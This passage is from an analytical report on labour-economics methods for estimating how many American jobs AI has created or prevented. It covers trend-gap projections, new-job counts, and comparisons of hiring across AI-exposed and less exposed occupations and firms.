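The people who mention AI did not pass the test for cohesion. Their résumés looked alike at first, with a ratio of 3.1, but the ratio fell to 0.9 when Nordfors deleted seven general terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "prompts". Deleting 15 technical terms instead raised it slightly above 3.1. People who mention AI therefore seem to have little else in common, and Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations instead of forming one of its own. A narrower group of technical specialists might still be cohesive, but the sample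 was too small to tell. The résumés come from a company's résumé-building tools, so they overrepresent people looking for work.

Profiles are even more sensitive to how people choose to describe themselves. LinkedIn estimates that one in five Americans has a job that did not exist in 2000, according to Newser's *20% of Today's Jobs Didn't Exist in 2000* (2025). Autor and colleagues matched only 18.3% of workers to census titles added since 1970, even though their period starts 30 years earlier. Their method misses some new work, but LinkedIn must also define a new job much more loosely.

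### How much work AI has created

Estimates of created work mix three things:

- New occupations, such as an engineer who specialises in building AI agents.
- New tasks in old occupations, such as a teacher checking whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's homework.
- More jobs in old occupations that supply AI, such as electricians who wire data centres.

Only the first two are new work. An extra electrician is a real job, but it doesn't show that AI is producing new specialities.

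The most prominent estimate, in The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, put the number of American jobs created by AI at about 1 million in September 2026. It is the sum of two figures. Five industries involved in building data centres have gained about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than if they had followed wider construction and manufacturing trends. Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists has grown by about 730,000 more since 2022 than if it had grown in line with professional employment overall.

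The Economist grants that AI did not create all of these jobs. The second calculation is more doubtful, because technical occupations might have grown faster than other professions anyway. Suppose 8 million people work in such occupations, which would grow by 3% a year without AI, while professional employment grows by 1.5%. After three and a half years, the calculation would overstate the number of jobs AI created by about 440,000. But if AI was also holding back the hiring of developers, the 730,000 is a net figure, and the gross number of jobs created would be higher.

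The article also mentions that AI may add jobs that the two calculations leave out, by making a service cheaper so that customers buy more of it. Paralegal employment rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 2.5% for all jobs. Jobs added this way would be in an existing occupation that uses AI, and The Economist doesn't estimate how many there are.

As a cross-check, it cites Levanon, whose estimate of 3 million missing office jobs is among the largest. He searched a database of career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI, either because the employer is an AI company or because the role is specific to AI. He estimates that these are roughly 1% of professional jobs, or on the order of 1 million. Those round numbers imply 100 million professional jobs, which seems too many when only a little over 160 million Americans have jobs of any kind. LinkedIn estimates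 that about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs were created between 2023 and 2025.

These figures support each other less than they seem to. Levanon's database consists mostly of LinkedIn career histories, so his estimate and LinkedIn's draw on much of the same data. Neither mainly counts electricians, so the natural comparison is The Economist's 730,000, which includes ordinary software developers. Some of the AI-specific jobs may also have replaced other jobs. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) reports that workers are moving into AI roles from research, data analysis and engineering, where openings have been declining.

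Dixon's survey suggests a much larger number. About 6% of his 1,250 respondents said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI. If that share held for all American workers, it would be nearly 10 million people, and AI would have created a third as much new work in under four years as Autor and colleagues found for a period of five decades.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the excess. The question was whether people had "landed a new job that did not previously exist" before the adoption of AI, with AI data labeler and AI compliance specialist as examples (the full text is in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*). Someone who was the first to fill an ordinary new post could say yes. So could someone who has since left the job, because the question covers the whole period since 2023.

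The 6% who said yes were only about 75 people. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 5% to 7%, and the respondents were volunteers from an online panel. If one in 20 clicked through without reading and half of those chose yes, they would account for 2.5 of the 6 percentage points. Since 90% said no, the survey is better evidence that such jobs are uncommon than of how many there are.

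### New tasks inside existing jobs

Much of the new work may never get its own job title. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff to use them.

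About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Most of the others involved producing content. People who did not use chatbots also took on some of the new work. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

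Humlum and Vestergaard also read workers' descriptions of their new tasks, which gives a check on false positives. The share of these tasks directly linked to AI ranged from 53% to 91% across occupations. In the occupation with the lowest share, almost half of the reported new tasks may have been ordinary changes in workers' duties.

These tasks did not noticeably change how much people worked or earned. Chatbot users' average earnings and recorded hours moved in line with those of comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out differences larger than 2%. Workers seem to have fitted the new tasks into their existing hours. Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages* similarly concludes that AI in Danish companies mainly changes the mix of tasks within exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey is now two years old, though, and does not cover the more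 autonomous AI agents that have spread since.

| Estimate | New occupations | New tasks in old occupations | More jobs in old occupations that supply AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist: about 1 million US jobs | Some, not counted separately | No | Probably most |
| Levanon: about 1 million US jobs | Yes | No | Yes, at AI companies |
| LinkedIn: about 640,000 US jobs | Yes, but may include renamed posts | No | Possibly |
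| Dixon: 6% of US workers | Yes, as intended | Possibly, through misreading | Possibly, through misreading |
| Humlum and Vestergaard: 8% to 17% of Danish chatbot users in exposed occupations | No | Yes | No |

### Why created jobs do not measure prevented ones

As with census titles, a count of new occupations from job ads can't show how many AI prevented without an estimate of how many would have appeared without AI. A count limited to AI jobs is even less informative. If investors put money into AI that would otherwise have gone into medical devices, for example, the count would include the new AI titles but miss any new specialities in medical devices that failed to appear as a result.

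AI can also create and prevent jobs at the same time. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment is rising in roles where AI helps workers and falling where it can replace them, with a modest net loss. The Economist compares its million jobs with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI, and says the jobs also appear "more than enough to offset weaker hiring" in many back-office roles. But it gives no total for the jobs that weaker hiring prevented, so its figures support only the comparison with layoffs.

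Subtracting the million from an estimate of missing jobs would also be a mistake, because an employment gap already nets out some of the jobs that AI creates. Levanon's estimate of 3 million already accounts for an AI engineer at a software company, but not for an electrician on a building site, whose industry it excludes.

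## Comparing employment with its earlier trend

Levanon's 3 million missing jobs and the 1.5 million that Irwin and Brown reported both come from projecting an earlier employment trend forward. The method needs only public payroll data, so anyone can repeat it, but the result depends heavily on which earlier years the researcher picks.

### The procedure

A trend-gap estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose the industries. Levanon used three series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll survey: information, financial activities, and professional and business services.
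2. Choose the baseline years. His run from January 2015 to December 2019, just before the pandemic.
3. Fit a log-linear trend, which is a straight line through the logarithm of monthly employment. A straight line in logarithms means growth by a constant percentage.
4. Project the trend forward from the last month of the baseline.
5. Subtract actual employment.

In symbols, the trend and the gap are

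log(employment in month t) = a + b × t

trend employment = employment in December 2019 × exp(b × months since December 2019)

gap = trend employment − actual employment

Levanon found growth of 1.9% a year, which makes b about 0.00157. His figures imply that these industries had about 33.3 million jobs in December 2019. Had the trend continued, they would have had 1.123 times as many by February 2026, 74 months later, or 37.4 million. Actual employment was about 34.4 million, which is about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below the trend.

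Employment moves smoothly from month to month, so a line fitted to five calm years has a very small statistical error. A small error within those years does not show whether growth would have continued at the same rate afterward.

### Why the two estimates differ

Levanon is chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills. In November 2026 the institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown, the report compares 31.9 million actual white-collar jobs with 33.4 million projected from the 2005–2019 trend. The gap of 1.5 million is half of what Levanon had estimated less than a year earlier.

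The two estimates probably cover slightly different industries. Levanon lists finance and insurance among the industries his estimate covers, but the official series for financial activities also includes 2.4 million jobs in real estate, rental and leasing. Without those jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31.9 million jobs in the three sectors in September 2026, which matches the figure in the institute's report. With them, the total is 34.3 million.

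The table starts with Levanon's estimate and makes one change at a time to reach the institute's estimate. It assumes that real estate has fallen as far behind its trend as the other industries have.

| Change | Effect on the gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon's estimate, early 2026 | – | 3.0 million |
| Move the date to September 2026 | +0.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Leave out real estate | −0.2 million | 3.2 million |
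| Use 2005–2019 instead of 2015–2019 | −1.7 million | 1.5 million |

The baseline therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the institute's path starts from the actual level of December 2019, as Levanon's does, it rises by about 1.2% a year. If the path follows the fitted line instead, it probably starts lower, because a line through the Great Recession would pass below employment at the end of 2019. In that case, some of the 1.7 million comes from the starting point rather than the growth rate.

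### Choosing the baseline years

Small differences in the assumed growth rate compound. Suppose a researcher projects employment seven years ahead for a group of industries with 30 million jobs. The projection is 34.2 million jobs at 1.9% annual growth, 33.3 million at 1.5% and 32.2 million at 1.0%. If actual employment is 32 million, the estimated shortfall is 2.2 million, 1.3 million or 0.2 million jobs, depending on the rate.

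The real figures are just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, and would have 2.3 million more jobs if that pace had continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Over-the-year change in total nonfarm employment, by industry* shows that growth was already slowing before the pandemic, from 647,000 jobs in 2018 to 553,000 in 2019. A much older baseline reverses the result. The Bureau's *Employment by Major Industry Sector* puts the three sectors at 27.6 million jobs in 2004 and 29.8 million in 2014, growth of only 0.8% a year.

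| Baseline | Growth | Date | Employment compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 (Levanon) | 1.9% a year | Early 2026 | 3.0 million below |
| 2010–2019 (Axios) | 569,000 jobs a year | Early 2026 | 2.3 million below |
| 2019 alone | 553,000 jobs a year | Early 2026 | About 2.3 million below |
| 2005–2019 (Burning Glass Institute) | About 1.2% a year | September 2026 | 1.5 million below |
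| 2004 to 2014 | 0.8% a year | September 2026 | About 1.6 million above |

Levanon argues that 1.9% is a structural rate because growth was steady for five years and across several sectors. But unemployment fell from 5.7% to 3.6% over those years, so some of the growth came from hiring people who had been out of work, which could not have continued indefinitely. A 2005–2019 baseline may instead set expected growth too low, because it includes the worst recession since the 1930s, whereas white-collar employment had recovered from the pandemic by late 2022. The 2004–2014 baseline is the least suitable because it ends before the recovery from that recession was complete.

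Professional forecasters expected far less than 1.9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used its 2014 figures to project 32.2 million jobs in the three sectors in 2024, about 2 million fewer than they have now. The sectors also made up 22.0% of all American jobs in 2024, compared with the 21.6% the bureau had projected, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. A reader who took the bureau's projection as the counterfactual would conclude that no jobs were missing. But AI could still have prevented jobs in these sectors, since they might have beaten the projection by more without it.

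### The case for blaming AI

Levanon offers three reasons to think that something structural, and probably technological, is holding back white-collar hiring. First, the gap is still widening, whereas a temporary disturbance should fade. Second, the gap is about 8% in all three sectors, and the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it, so it is much broader than a correction in the technology industry. Third, output has kept growing while employment has not.

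The evidence on output is the strongest of the three. In *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon compares inflation-adjusted GDP by industry with payroll employment up to the third quarter of 2025. For decades white-collar output and employment grew together outside recessions, but since 2022 output has risen while employment has stalled. Growth in output per employee has sped up much more in these sectors than in the rest of the private economy. Weak demand is an unlikely cause of the stall, because companies with too few customers do not usually produce more with fewer people. The measure is rough, since it counts employees instead of hours and industries are defined slightly differently in the GDP and payroll data. Levanon also says that AI's role cannot be isolated with these data.

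A widening gap is much weaker evidence, because any lasting slowdown in growth produces one. In the 30-million-job example, if growth falls from 1.9% to 1.0% because the workforce is ageing, the gap widens every year and reaches about 2 million in the seventh year, without any effect from AI. The gap can also widen while employment is rising. Professional and business services, the source of two-thirds of Levanon's 3 million, added about 190,000 jobs between February and October 2026, according to FRED's *All Employees, Professional and Business Services* (2026). That is about 1.3% a year, which is healthy growth but slower than the trend.

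The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole cause. White-collar employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and started to fall before many companies could have used the technology. Axios suggests that companies cut staff in 2023 because they had hired too many people, streamlined their work to cope, and then kept headcount down from 2025 by using AI or in expectation of it.

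That sequence sets a rough upper limit on AI's effect. The trend in Levanon's estimate rises by about 0.7 million jobs a year, while employment fell by about 0.2 million a year, so the gap grew by about 0.9 million a year. If AI had little effect on office hiring before 2025, at most about 1 million of the 3 million jobs missing in early 2026 could be due to it. The limit would be higher if employers had held back hiring in 2023 and 2024 because they expected AI to do the work.

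Other economists doubt that the effect is large. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that AI has had a small effect on overall employment so far, though AI may be part of the reason that new graduates are struggling. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to automation by the company's model Claude. Unemployment figures can miss prevented jobs, so McCrory's result is better evidence against widespread dismissals than against a hiring gap.

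### Other explanations for the gap

The main rivals to AI predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI | The gap opens after companies adopt AI, is largest in the most exposed industries, and comes with rising output per worker |
| Higher interest rates | The gap opens after rates rise, is largest in industries that depend on borrowing, comes with slower output, and closes after rates fall |
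| Pandemic over-hiring | Employment rises above its trend, then falls back to it and stops |
| Slower labour-force growth | Growth slows in most industries while unemployment stays low |
| Offshoring | US jobs fall in work that people can do remotely, while jobs in the same companies or their suppliers grow abroad |
| Tax changes | The gap opens in 2022 in software and research, and closes after 2025 |

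Interest rates fit the start of the decline better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before white-collar employment peaked. Home building, which depends heavily on borrowing, lost about 40,000 jobs, or 1.2%, in the year to October 2026. But the gap kept widening after the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024. Output also rose, which is hard to explain if high borrowing costs were the main cause.

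Over-hiring explains the fall in employment better than it explains the gap between employment and the institute's path. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, so it was about 32.6 million then. If the institute's path rises by 1.2% a year, it was at about 32.1 million that month. Employers therefore had about 0.5 million more workers than the path implied. Shedding them would have brought employment back to the path, but it is now 1.5 million below.

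Employment had only just caught up with Levanon's faster trend by late 2022, so by that measure there was no excess to correct. Whether companies over-hired therefore depends on the same choice of baseline. Defenders of the over-hiring explanation could reply that companies learned from cutting staff how few people they needed, but then the lasting cause is how they reorganised their work.

Slower growth of the labour force could account for a large part of the gap. Before generative AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in *Projections overview and highlights, 2019–29* that total employment would grow by only 0.4% a year, as the population aged and the recovery from the Great Recession ended. Its annual totals show that employment grew by 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by about 0.7% a year from 2019 to 2025. If white-collar growth had slowed by the same amount, from 1.9% to about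 1.2%, Levanon's gap would shrink from 3 million to about 1.4 million.

This adjustment probably goes too far, because the white-collar shortfall is part of why total employment slowed. Worker shortages are also a poor explanation for weak office hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab's analysts expect retirements, lower immigration and lower birth rates to cause steep losses of workers in some fields, but they see shortages as less of a problem in white-collar sectors, according to HR Dive. White-collar employment fell by 1.9% after November 2022 while other private employment rose by 4.1%, and slower labour-force growth would not cause that difference.

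Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI, because companies can send abroad much of the office work that software can do. Over the year to October 2026, employment fell by 3.3% in business support services, which include call centres, and by 1.1% in computer systems design. Either AI or offshoring could account for these declines, and either would tend to raise output per American worker. Researchers cannot tell the two apart using US payroll data, because any jobs moved abroad would appear in the records of countries such as India and the Philippines.

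The tax explanation is that, from 2022, US law made companies spread their deductions for research and software development over at least five years, which raised the immediate cost of employing developers. Congress restored the full deduction for research done in the United States in 2025. The 2022 rule could have affected software companies, but it can't explain much of the gap, because most of the gap is outside the information sector. Computer systems design was also still losing jobs more than a year after Congress reversed the rule, though employers may take time to respond.

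The causes could overlap, and there may be others. Urwin (2025) reports in *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* that the Yale and Brookings researchers who tracked the occupational mix also pointed to tariffs and changes in the number of graduates.

### Checks on a trend-gap estimate

The most useful check is a placebo projection, which applies the same method to a period before generative AI. A reliable method should find little or no gap in that period. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual totals for all American jobs. Each row shows a log-linear trend fitted to five years of data and projected to 2019, when unemployment was low.

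| Baseline | Growth | Projected jobs in 2019 | Actual jobs in 2019 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 1.4% a year | 177.7 million | 162.8 million | 14.9 million below (8.4%) |
| 2010–2014 | 1.5% a year | 161.9 million | 162.8 million | 1.0 million above (0.6%) |

The projection from 2010–2014 works well. The projection from 2003–2007 gives a gap of 8.4%, slightly larger in percentage terms than Levanon's. That gap appears twelve years after the baseline and three years before ChatGPT, with the Great Recession and the ageing of the population in between. A large gap is therefore good evidence that something changed after the baseline years, but it doesn't show what changed.

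A placebo test on the white-collar sectors themselves is a similar reason for caution. *Employment by major industry sector*, an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics table, lists 28.0 million jobs in them in 2000 and 27.0 million in 2010, so any rising trend from 2000 would have shown more than a million missing jobs by 2010. Two recessions caused much of that gap, and the United States has had no comparable slump since 2022.

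A second check is to compare employment in industries where AI can do few of the tasks with its earlier trend. If these industries have also fallen behind their trends, part of the white-collar gap must have a more general cause. The table shows the change in employment from October 2025 to October 2026, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted figures.

| Office industries | Change | Other industries | Change |
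|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −3.0% | Leisure and hospitality | +0.1% |
| Commercial banking | −1.9% | Transportation and warehousing | +0.3% |
| Computer systems design | −1.1% | Retail | +0.4% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.0% | Manufacturing | +0.6% |
| Legal services | +1.9% | Construction | +1.5% |
| Management and technical consulting | +2.5% | Health care and social assistance | +2.2% |

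Over the past year, employment in the three white-collar sectors together, excluding real estate, grew by 0.2%. Hotels and restaurants, warehouses and shops grew by about the same amount, and private employment outside health care and social assistance grew by only 0.4%, so weak hiring has not been limited to offices. Growth also varied widely among office industries. Levanon names consulting and legal services among the sectors behind the shortfall, but both grew at least as fast as his trend over the year, while insurance and banking shrank.

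One year is too short to judge a gap that opened over several. A fuller version would measure how far each group of industries is from its own earlier trend, and subtract the general shortfall from the white-collar one:

gap specific to office work = white-collar gap (%) − gap in the comparison industries (%)

If office employment were 8% below its trend and employment in the comparison industries 5% below, only the difference, 3% of the trend level or about 1.1 million jobs in Levanon's data, would need an explanation specific to offices. This comparison works only if AI has not affected the comparison industries indirectly, for example because graduates who could not find office work took jobs there.

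Comparisons with other countries can help rule out causes specific to the United States. American tax law, for example, cannot explain a shortfall that also appears in Canada, Britain and Denmark. If white-collar employment stayed on trend in a country whose offices had adopted AI just as quickly, that would be evidence against AI as the cause. A shared shortfall would not rule out higher interest rates, however, because central banks in many countries raised rates at around the same time.

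Revisions to the employment data can also change the gap. According to FRED's *All Employees, Professional and Business Services* (2026), the first official estimate for the sector in December 2025 was 22.517 million jobs, and by April it had been revised to 22.372 million. That revision of 145,000 jobs is about a tenth of the institute's gap, and it happened without any change in hiring.

Even forecasts that explicitly account for the size of the workforce can be far off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) projected that the economy would add 15.3 million jobs between 2008 and 2018. By the bureau's later count it added 11.6 million, a shortfall of 3.7 million that generative AI could not have caused.

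A trend-gap estimate should therefore be given as a range across several defensible baselines, with a separate range for AI's share. If trend growth is assumed to be between 1.2% and 1.9% a year, the white-collar gap in early 2026 would be between about 1.4 million and 3 million jobs. AI's share of either figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of it, depending on how much the rival explanations account for and when AI began to affect hiring. Levanon allows for a "generous haircut" that would leave 2 million missing jobs, but this adjusts for uncertainty about the trend and does not estimate how many of those jobs are missing because of AI.

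## Comparing hiring where exposure to AI is high and where it is low

Another way to estimate what hiring would have been without AI is to compare two groups of workers over the same months, one in occupations or firms where AI can do much of the work and one where it can do little. Anything that slows hiring equally in both groups does not affect the difference between them, whereas a comparison with an earlier trend cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed after the baseline years.

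### How the comparison works

The researcher ranks occupations by AI exposure, or sorts firms by whether they have adopted AI, and compares employment before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The growth of the less exposed group serves as the counterfactual for the exposed group:

shortfall = 1 − (exposed jobs now ÷ exposed jobs in late 2022) ÷ (less exposed jobs now ÷ less exposed jobs in late 2022)

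Suppose the number of young workers falls from 1,000 to 890 in exposed occupations and rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in less exposed ones. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would also have 1,100 young workers. The shortfall is therefore 210 workers, or 19% of 1,100, although their number of young workers fell by only 110.

The regression version of this comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, can adjust for other characteristics of the occupations. It can also include a separate effect for each firm in each month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. All versions assume that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers usually check this assumption by testing whether the groups grew at similar rates before 2022.

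### Judged exposure and recorded use

The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2024 article by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors. They rated the tasks in O\*NET by whether a language model, or software built on one, could substantially shorten the time each takes. In simplified form, an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass this test. If 12 of a bookkeeper's 20 tasks passed, the score would be 0.6. The ratings are judgements about what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

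Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's model Claude to O\*NET tasks to measure how much people use it for the work of each occupation. It also separates conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which it helps a person do it. Using these records has the advantage of excluding tasks that nobody gives to AI. But the index covers only one company's customers, and a student who asks for help with a programming exercise may raise the score for programmers.

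Any fixed exposure score goes out of date when employers change what jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for AI exposure, based on their wording. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the fall came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39.5% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. If an employer rewrites an analyst's post to include less work that AI can do, AI has not prevented a job. But O\*NET surveys each occupation only about every five years, so scores built on its task lists can miss such a change for a long time.

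### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American comparison uses records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They grouped occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure scores and grouped workers by age.

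The worked example uses their numbers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, well within the range of 5% to 16% for age groups in the less exposed occupations.

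Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large gap among them has little effect on total employment.

The headline figure has changed between versions of the paper, partly because the method changed. The November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline, from a regression that removed firm-wide shocks. The newer 19% figure is an unadjusted comparison. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

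The gap came from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, hiring rates dropped further in highly exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, while the drop in separation rates was no smaller. Separations would have risen if employers had been dismissing these workers to make way for AI. If AI is the cause, nearly all the missing jobs were prevented from being created, and few were lost to dismissals.

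In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Ahn and Carollo found a similar pattern in the government's household survey. They combined exposure scores with a measure of adoption, the share of job adverts that ask for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the rate at which unemployed people find jobs has fallen more for workers high on both measures than for others, though there are recent signs of recovery among the most affected workers. The rate at which people lose jobs has changed little between the groups. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

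Employers do not seem to have cut pay instead of reducing hiring. Base pay changed similarly across exposure groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The way people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using three measures from the Anthropic index at once. Employment of workers aged 22–25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. The measure of AI helping people had no significant effect at that age and a small positive one, 2.4 points, for workers aged 41–49. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part.

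### How much of the payroll gap other causes could explain

The table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. The gap is employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has observed since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

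| Adjusting for | Ages 22–25, percentage points | Approximate 95% range | Ages 35–40, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 | −1.1 |
| Whether people can do the work from home | −17.3 | −25.1 to −9.5 | +1.5 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 | +1.3 |
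| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at knowledge that people learn from books and courses, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range. They also find the gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so trouble among graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

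**Interest rates.** Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected office work.

Using online profiles and job adverts, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found that exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because the teams used different data or defined junior workers differently.

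Employment of young workers in the most and least exposed occupations did not move together before 2022. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points in the most exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points by mid-2026. The fall had undone the pandemic gain by November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there.

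The pace of the decline is weaker evidence of an AI effect than its length is. The gap moved by 13 points in the 29 months or so before ChatGPT, about 0.45 a month, and by 17 points in the 43 months after, about 0.40 a month. So the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. One slow cause that began in 2020 could have produced the same decline. A study by Morgan Frank and co-authors also found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

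A general hiring freeze would hurt young people most, because they are just starting out and depend on being hired. It would also hit exposed occupations harder in this age band, because exposed jobs often require a degree and so more of their entrants arrive at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18–21.

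**Workers moving between the groups.** If graduates who cannot find exposed jobs take less exposed ones, AI enlarges the comparison group, and the gap overstates the number of missing jobs. Of every 100 workers aged 22–25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, so exposed occupations had 12 fewer workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. In the extreme case where AI caused the entire increase of four workers in less exposed occupations, that group would otherwise have stayed at 43, and the shortfall would be about six workers, or 11%.

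Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the rate at which workers switch between exposure groups did not change meaningfully. But that rate does not count graduates who started out in a less exposed job because no exposed one was open, since they never switched.

ADP's clients in the study are larger than average, and few have under 10 employees. The American Community Survey, which covers the whole population, shows a much smaller gap over the shorter period for which it is available. The table compares the two datasets for young workers between 2022 and 2024.

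| Sector | Gap in ADP records, percentage points | Gap in the national survey, percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The two sources agree closely on white-collar services and disagree mainly on education, health and government. Some of the disagreement may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 change to how it weights survey respondents. Young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers outside ADP's sample, such as hospitals and schools. The 19% therefore reasonably describes young workers at larger firms that use ADP, but it is not a national estimate.

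**The choice of score.** With five other exposure measures, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%, while the least exposed occupations grew. Unemployment figures are less consistent. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, tried five exposure measures and found significant differences in unemployment with only two, both small. Unemployment figures would miss many of the people whom nobody hired, so this result is weaker evidence than a similar one from payroll data would be.

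### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not employers use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that were using it. Their data, from Revelio Labs, link LinkedIn résumés to job adverts at about 281,000 American firms. They searched 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They count a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025.

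By this test, 10,433 firms were adopters. They made up 3.7% of all firms and had about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and kept doing so. The junior decline was concentrated in exposed occupations, which shrank by about 7% relative to less exposed ones at the same firms.

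Résumés show when people join and leave, so Hosseini and Lichtinger could split the decline into hires, separations and promotions. Relative to other firms, the average adopter made 4.0 fewer junior hires a quarter and had 1.1 fewer junior separations, a net difference of about 2.9 junior workers a quarter. As in the earlier example of the 1,000-post firm, counting only missing hires would overstate the number of missing jobs, here by more than a third. Promotions out of junior jobs rose slightly, which had little effect on the decline.

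Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall in hires at about 80% of the earlier average of 5.06 a quarter. That average appears to cover the whole sample, in which other firms outnumber adopters by 26 to one. Adopters are much bigger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

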